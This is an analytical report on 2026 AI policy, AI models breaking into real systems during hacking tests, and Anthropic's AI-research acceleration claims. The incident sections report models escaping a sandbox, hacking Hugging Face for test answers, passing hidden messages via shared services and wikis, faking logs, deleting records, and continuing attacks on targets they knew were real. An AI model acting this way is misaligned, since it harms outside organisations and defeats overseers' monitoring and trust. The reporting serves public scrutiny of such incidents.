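In late April the White House's cyber office met twice with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of advanced models, including Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them.

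Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, and several companies had planned to send executives to the ceremony. He cancelled the signing, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS News reported. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had left his White House post, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump was not keen on the order himself, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

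The law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico, wrote that a May draft proposed a voluntary 90-day review. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, helped write the final version. A source told Axios that he secured a 30-day limit, kept the review voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory, and restricted it to advanced models. Trump signed this version, the government's main response to Anthropic's warning, on June 2 without a ceremony.

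The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

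The 30 days in the order come before a stage in which only the trusted partners have the model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order envisages this limited release first. Many news reports shortened the provision to 30 days before release, which suggests that the public gets the model when the 30 days are up. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos when it gave chosen defenders early access, so the order turned one company's decision into a pattern for others, with the government getting access before the partners.

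The order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmark also covers only hacking, not biological weapons, which were the subject of the companies' precautionary classifications in 2025. Other parts of the order tell agencies to strengthen government computer systems, help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

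Eight days later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went further, calling for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that it was unclear what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials were still testing a model or disagreed with its developer. Before seeing the order's final text, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget, for *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, that an opaque process would let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked politically.

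The process may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Levi and colleagues advised companies that declining to take part might make it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

### Two models taken offline

In a letter on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The June 2 order had disclaimed any licensing power of its own, but the disclaimer did not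 cover the export controls the department used.

The administration feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed the safeguards by asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. This is only Anthropic's account of the dispute, but it is specific enough that the government could have contradicted it in public.

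In April, Anthropic stressed how far Mythos surpassed other models, but in June it argued that what officials had seen was ordinary. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about the unrestricted model and the second was about what a narrow gap in Fable's safeguards had exposed. Still, the episode showed companies that a government they have alarmed may shut down their product, so a company that finds a real danger has a reason to keep quiet about it.

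In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter also cited commitments to report security risks and malicious use, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

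### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents, as reported in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

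Keeping the benchmark secret can be justified, since attackers could learn from its tasks and developers could train their models on them. The reasons for also keeping the rules on confidentiality, timing and eligibility secret are less clear. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

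The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters because a British government institute ran the most useful public test of Mythos. If American rules prevented that kind of access, the public would lose one of its few ways to check companies' claims.

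In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its own evaluations. Gizmodo's summary of that report names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. It also says some officials thought the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

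Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another official on June 26 about "reports" of the instruction (Senator Ted Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter doesn't independently confirm the reports, but it shows that a senator from the president's own party took them seriously. Four days later, Budd publicly called for CAISI to resume publishing (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The press reports of the instruction are therefore best treated as credible, though the government has not openly confirmed them.

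By November the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), this raised concerns about the centre's independence. Without published methods or results, outsiders can't tell whether the government test a company's model passed was demanding or easy. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

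### Did Mythos change the policy?

Mythos clearly affected what officials did in April. Bessent and Powell called the bank chiefs together because of it, and the White House's cyber office discussed it by name a few weeks later. The June order also suggests its influence. The order concentrated on hacking and on coordinating patches, the two subjects of Anthropic's announcement, while an administration with general worries about AI would probably have included biological weapons.

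There were also other causes. AI companies were already letting American and British agencies test models before release, and CyberScoop described the May draft as partly a way of formalising that relationship. The Biden administration had also obtained voluntary promises of testing in 2023. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that on May 5 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These arrangements help explain why the order took the form of voluntary access, but not why an administration that had spent a year dismantling AI safety policy reversed course that spring.

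Without Anthropic's announcement, the White House might still have acted by the end of the year in response to other models. By early May, GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos at some hacking tasks, and officials were also worried about Chinese developers. But OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, and that release would probably not have led officials to summon the heads of the banks.

The administration also had a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. People familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to this dispute. That seems right for April, since the Federal Reserve had no part in the dispute. It is harder to rule out the dispute as a factor in the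 June export controls, which applied only to Anthropic and concerned a weakness that, by the company's account, gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. Politico had reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Lobbying mostly affected the order's terms. Leading AI companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios, and Sacks got the review shortened. The evidence suggests that the government acted when it did and focused on hacking largely because of Mythos, and that it required little because of existing agreements and lobbying.

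### What officials had to go on

Officials had better evidence available for some of these decisions than for others.

| Date in 2026 | Official act | Evidence known to have been available |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Meeting with bank chiefs | Private talks with Anthropic and the documents it published that day |
| June 2 | Executive order | The same, plus published British tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 |
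| June 12 | Export controls | A report of a way round Fable's safeguards, and earlier joint testing with Anthropic |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | The Commerce Department's new assessment and Anthropic's promises |
| From August | Reviews under the framework | Results from the classified benchmark |

Officials may have had intelligence or test results that they did not disclose, and the June order does not cite the British tests. But by June they could have checked Anthropic's central claim against a source the company did not control, which the public record does not show they could do in April. The most drastic decision, shutting down a model that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use, was also the least well supported, as far as outsiders can tell. Officials can reasonably hold a meeting based on a company's word, but a shutdown of that scale calls for evidence that somebody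 else can examine.

### Anthropic's bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that a federal judge would make the final decision.

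Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. The companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making publicly since June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that those proposals would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. "Significant" is a looser standard than the draft's "foreseeable" and "imminent", so on this point the draft appears to require more of the government than the public proposals did.

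Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concerns about safety. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune also had a rival proposal. Sources had told Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

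The draft bill partly conflicts with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was promoting state regulation at the expense of start-ups. The bill would override some state laws, and the June proposals covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, so they would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals but not start-ups.

Anthropic is more open to a different charge of self-interest. Its warnings helped make Congress willing to regulate AI, and it then offered a bill that would make it hard for the government to stop one of its models. The June shutdown gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want a judge and a high standard of proof, since the evidence it described at the time would have fallen far short of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Wanting protection from arbitrary orders is legitimate, and Anthropic had asked for a fair statutory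 process during the shutdown.

But the standard would also exclude many of the dangers Anthropic has warned about. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in 2025, it said only that it could not rule out that the model needed them. A government lawyer who told a judge the same thing would almost certainly fail to show an imminent risk.

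## Models that broke into real systems during tests, 2026: who disclosed what

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests that the systems' owners were not involved in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had at least one such case, and models that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried and failed to do the same. Most of the tests were hacking exercises, run without the safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking with a model. Some of the organisations disclosed the events in long technical reports, while Google made a statement only after a newspaper asked.

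### Hugging Face and OpenAI

The first disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that an intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events but did not know which model was responsible. It assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted model that anyone can download. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a downloadable Chinese model.

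Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had carried out the break-in. It had been testing their hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

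OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, along with a technical report. Copies of the models had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service since May 12, and one had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both problems in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not know about the messages, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests after repairs. The models broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and 13. OpenAI found the activity through a security alert on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

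OpenAI went public one day after learning that its models were responsible, but about eight weeks after employees first saw a model online without permission. It admitted that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also said that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been switched on for these tests. The attack was unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had the right answer but kept going on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it.

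How OpenAI learned of the activity is still in dispute. OpenAI says its own security team discovered it, while California's attorney general says in a lawsuit that the company learned of it from Hugging Face. The alert came three days after Hugging Face published its notice, so the notice may have helped OpenAI make the connection even if its own monitoring flagged the activity.

### Anthropic's review and its correction

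OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

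All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking exercises for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
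- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection, so readers cannot estimate how often a model with that access misbehaves.

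Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test set-up was more to blame than the model. It contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which the models had broken through the barrier themselves. It also said its newest model had stopped when it identified where it was.

Anthropic revised much of this account in a later assessment. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, because the only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic described the model's behaviour as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards continuing. The newest model may have stopped by chance, since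 it usually continued when the researchers replayed its run.

The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to a graphic in the assessment, Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post did not mention.

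Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, and it explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly. But most news coverage followed the July version, whose errors all made the company look better.

### The British institute, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of mistake, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. The tests ran from July 25 to 28, several days after OpenAI's admission, according to Willison (2026), who kept a running log of these cases. The institute found models taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second user to vouch for it. A stranger warned that the code was malware. The institute said the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real harm.

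The institute's rate was about 16% (19 in 122), thousands of times Anthropic's. That gap probably overstates the difference in the models' behavior, because every run in the institute's tests had a live connection and the institute counted any unsanctioned action, not just successful break-ins.

Meta confirmed a case on August 5, after The Information reported it. A Meta spokesperson said that an error by Irregular had let Meta's Muse Spark model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's system. OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test by Irregular at about the same time.

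In May, again in tests run by Irregular, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Google knew by July but confirmed it only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal asked. It explained that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. Anthropic had presented the same behaviour as good news in a post it published voluntarily.

| Tester | When it happened | When the tester knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed first | Detail given | Cause named |
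|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 10–13 | July 20, with warning signs from late May | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face | Technical reports from both companies | Unknown software flaws, misaligned models, missing safeguards |
| Anthropic (three cases) | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic | Two long reports and a transcript | Misconfiguration; later, misaligned models as well |
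| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | August | After August 31 | Anthropic | A short summary | As above |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25–28 | | By August 5 | The institute | Technical paper | Internet access given on purpose |
| Meta | | | August 5 | The Information | Spokesperson's statement | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | July | September 18 | Wall Street Journal | Statement to the newspaper | Test run by Irregular |
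| OpenAI (wikis and RubyGems) | From May | | September | Outside researchers | The researchers' reports | |

### What outsiders found

In late July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, though its models had used exposed credentials on a few other services. More cases came out in September. Four researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks in the spring exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. According to Willison, the agents were doing web research, not hacking, and had found they could cooperate by leaving notes where others would see them. Three of the same researchers then reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language.

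OpenAI itself disclosed six more cases that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents dating back to May. People found several of these cases only once they had a reason to look, so it is hard to know how many remain undiscovered.

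Anthropic had a smaller episode of this kind. On October 9 it described some of its agents' activity on websites it did not name. The New York Times then reported, citing two people with knowledge of the incidents, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had described new controls meant to prevent that. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The eleven-day pause was expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It was also a sensible step for a company that regulators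 were already investigating.

### METR's investigations

METR, the evaluation group that compared companies' safety policies, investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Their August report found that around 1,200 agents discovered the shared messages, about 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs.

The investigators could see a lot, but only within limits set by OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they could examine 18 days, from June 26 to July 13. That period covers the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the warning signs in May or the six days in July when the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report is good independent evidence about the models' behaviour, but the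 public has only OpenAI's account of what its managers knew and when.

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic said METR could have as long as it needed, though the company still had to agree to any extension. The broader terms would let METR contradict Anthropic on more points.

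### "Escape", "misconfiguration" and "rogue"

The word "escape" fits the Hugging Face case, because the models broke through a barrier that OpenAI had built. In the cases that Anthropic and Meta described, the models used a connection that someone had left open, and in the British tests the connection was deliberate, so the word does not fit. The Wall Street Journal nevertheless called Google's case a "breakout" in its headline, a word that makes a model sound more capable than one that used an open connection.

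"Misconfiguration" accurately describes how the models got online, but not what they did next. Meta's statement blamed Irregular for the error. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. The misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was dealing with a real company, which Anthropic's later assessment addressed much more directly.

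"Rogue" is the most contested of the three. Fatimah's article for the broadcaster DW, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), attributes the word to OpenAI, but OpenAI's July post does not use it. California's attorney general dismissed talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also objected to the word and wanted to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

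The attorney general has a point, because "rogue" shifts blame from a company to its software. But the word is partly accurate, since no person had told any of the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI published reasoning in which one agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and the attack went ahead. Other agents refused to take part. The British institute's term, "unsanctioned agent behaviour", is duller but probably the best available, since it describes the act without assigning blame.

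Some reporting also got simpler facts wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack's 17,000 actions took place "in a matter of hours". Hugging Face had written that the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend. It was Hugging Face's own AI-assisted analysis that took hours.

### Was it advertising?

Martin Alderson, whose commentary Willison cites, asked in his title whether the Hugging Face attack was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". OpenAI's July post gives some support to the suspicion of marketing. It described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well its model could hack, and encouraged defenders to apply for access. Its headline presented the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face. Willison joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench",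 as if the break-ins were a benchmark for companies to compete on.

The timing is hard to reconcile with a publicity plan. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police before OpenAI said anything. Meta and Google confirmed their cases after journalists found out, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. If an intrusion were good advertising, Google would have had good reason to announce its own in July, when its rivals were getting the attention. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that Gemini's break-ins were unimpressive, and that OpenAI wrote most about its most spectacular case. But the victim in that case had 17,000 logged events, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

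The marketing was mostly in how OpenAI described the incident once it had to disclose it. That is little reason to doubt the hazard, because the evidence does not depend on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face published its own technical account, which is 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, no victim came forward with its own evidence after Anthropic reported a spying campaign in 2025.

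In August, OpenAI also used the incident to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) raised the possibility that tougher rules would give the company an advantage over competitors.

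### What the law required

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

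Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack because it "did not meet the threshold". Under the law's definition of a reportable incident, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only for an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A press release on the California State Senate website had described the covered incidents more loosely, as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control".

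One other part of the definition might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and METR found that agents had faked their logs. A regulator could have argued that the incident qualified, though it would have been difficult to show the higher catastrophic risk.

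Even if a report had been mandatory, the public would not have seen it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which companies file, and California's public records law does not cover the reports. The state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

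New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 could not have applied to these incidents, because neither takes effect until January 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might catch a problem that a company has missed or would rather not disclose, whereas a reporting deadline starts only once the company decides it has something to report.

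The European Union has come closest to applying its rules. Its AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reports go to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for companies to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this helps to assess or reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

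It is unclear how far the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules cover a break-in during a test. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. It did not file one about the RubyGems incident, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the Hugging Face attack but might not cover future incidents.

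The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. News emerged in October that it had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. No fine had been made public by early December.

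*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 16 that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

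These are allegations, which OpenAI will have a chance to answer. But Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but the total is far higher than the number of incidents OpenAI had described publicly. It came out through a state investigation, not through any reporting law.

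## Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up AI research, 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met one of its own danger thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders cannot notice faster research inside a company the way Hugging Face noticed a break-in, so the public depends on what the company publishes, and the company may be tempted to understate the speedup.

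### Why faster research counts as a danger

Faster AI research could do harm indirectly, by starting a feedback loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one sooner. *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Anthropic published in June, calls the end point recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. The essay warns that this might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, adds that sudden progress in fields such as weapons and energy could upset the balance of power between countries. A faster pace also gives safety researchers and legislators less time to respond to each advance.

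*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

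Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but did not work on its study of Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on both computing power and the efficiency of its training methods. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress doubles only when methods improve three times as fast as before (½ + 3 × ½ = 2).

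Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, experiments and labour matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gave a range of four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. She noted that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The staff figure is weak support for her estimate because it came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji.

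### What the August report left out

In its second risk report, a 186-page document published on August 14, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, found Anthropic less sure of this rating than before, partly because the models had reached top scores on the best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the main message that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

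METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "by less than a factor of 2", covers 1.2 as well as 1.97, and most readers would have assumed the figure was well below 2.

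METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR rightly complained that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 figure from METR's review but didn't, so it was evidently not too sensitive to publish in November. It may have been more sensitive in August, but a sentence admitting doubt about whether the models had crossed the threshold would have revealed very little to rivals.

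The omission doesn't seem to be part of a general policy of concealment. The same report revealed that Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to. But this was the second time METR had criticized Anthropic's reporting on this risk. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse.

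Anthropic's public estimates then rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later estimate was about 1.7 times.

| Date in 2026 | Document | On the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Faster "by less than a factor of 2" |
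| October 26 | Securities filing | The company might recognise a big acceleration only after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier rate |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
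| November 10 | Second amendment | Threshold met |

The last two rows are compatible because the system card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the company's whole direction. Anthropic based the November 10 decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current ones. It did not name the future models or give the speed-up it expected. Zinner defends relying on expectations because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research is done. However, outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast.

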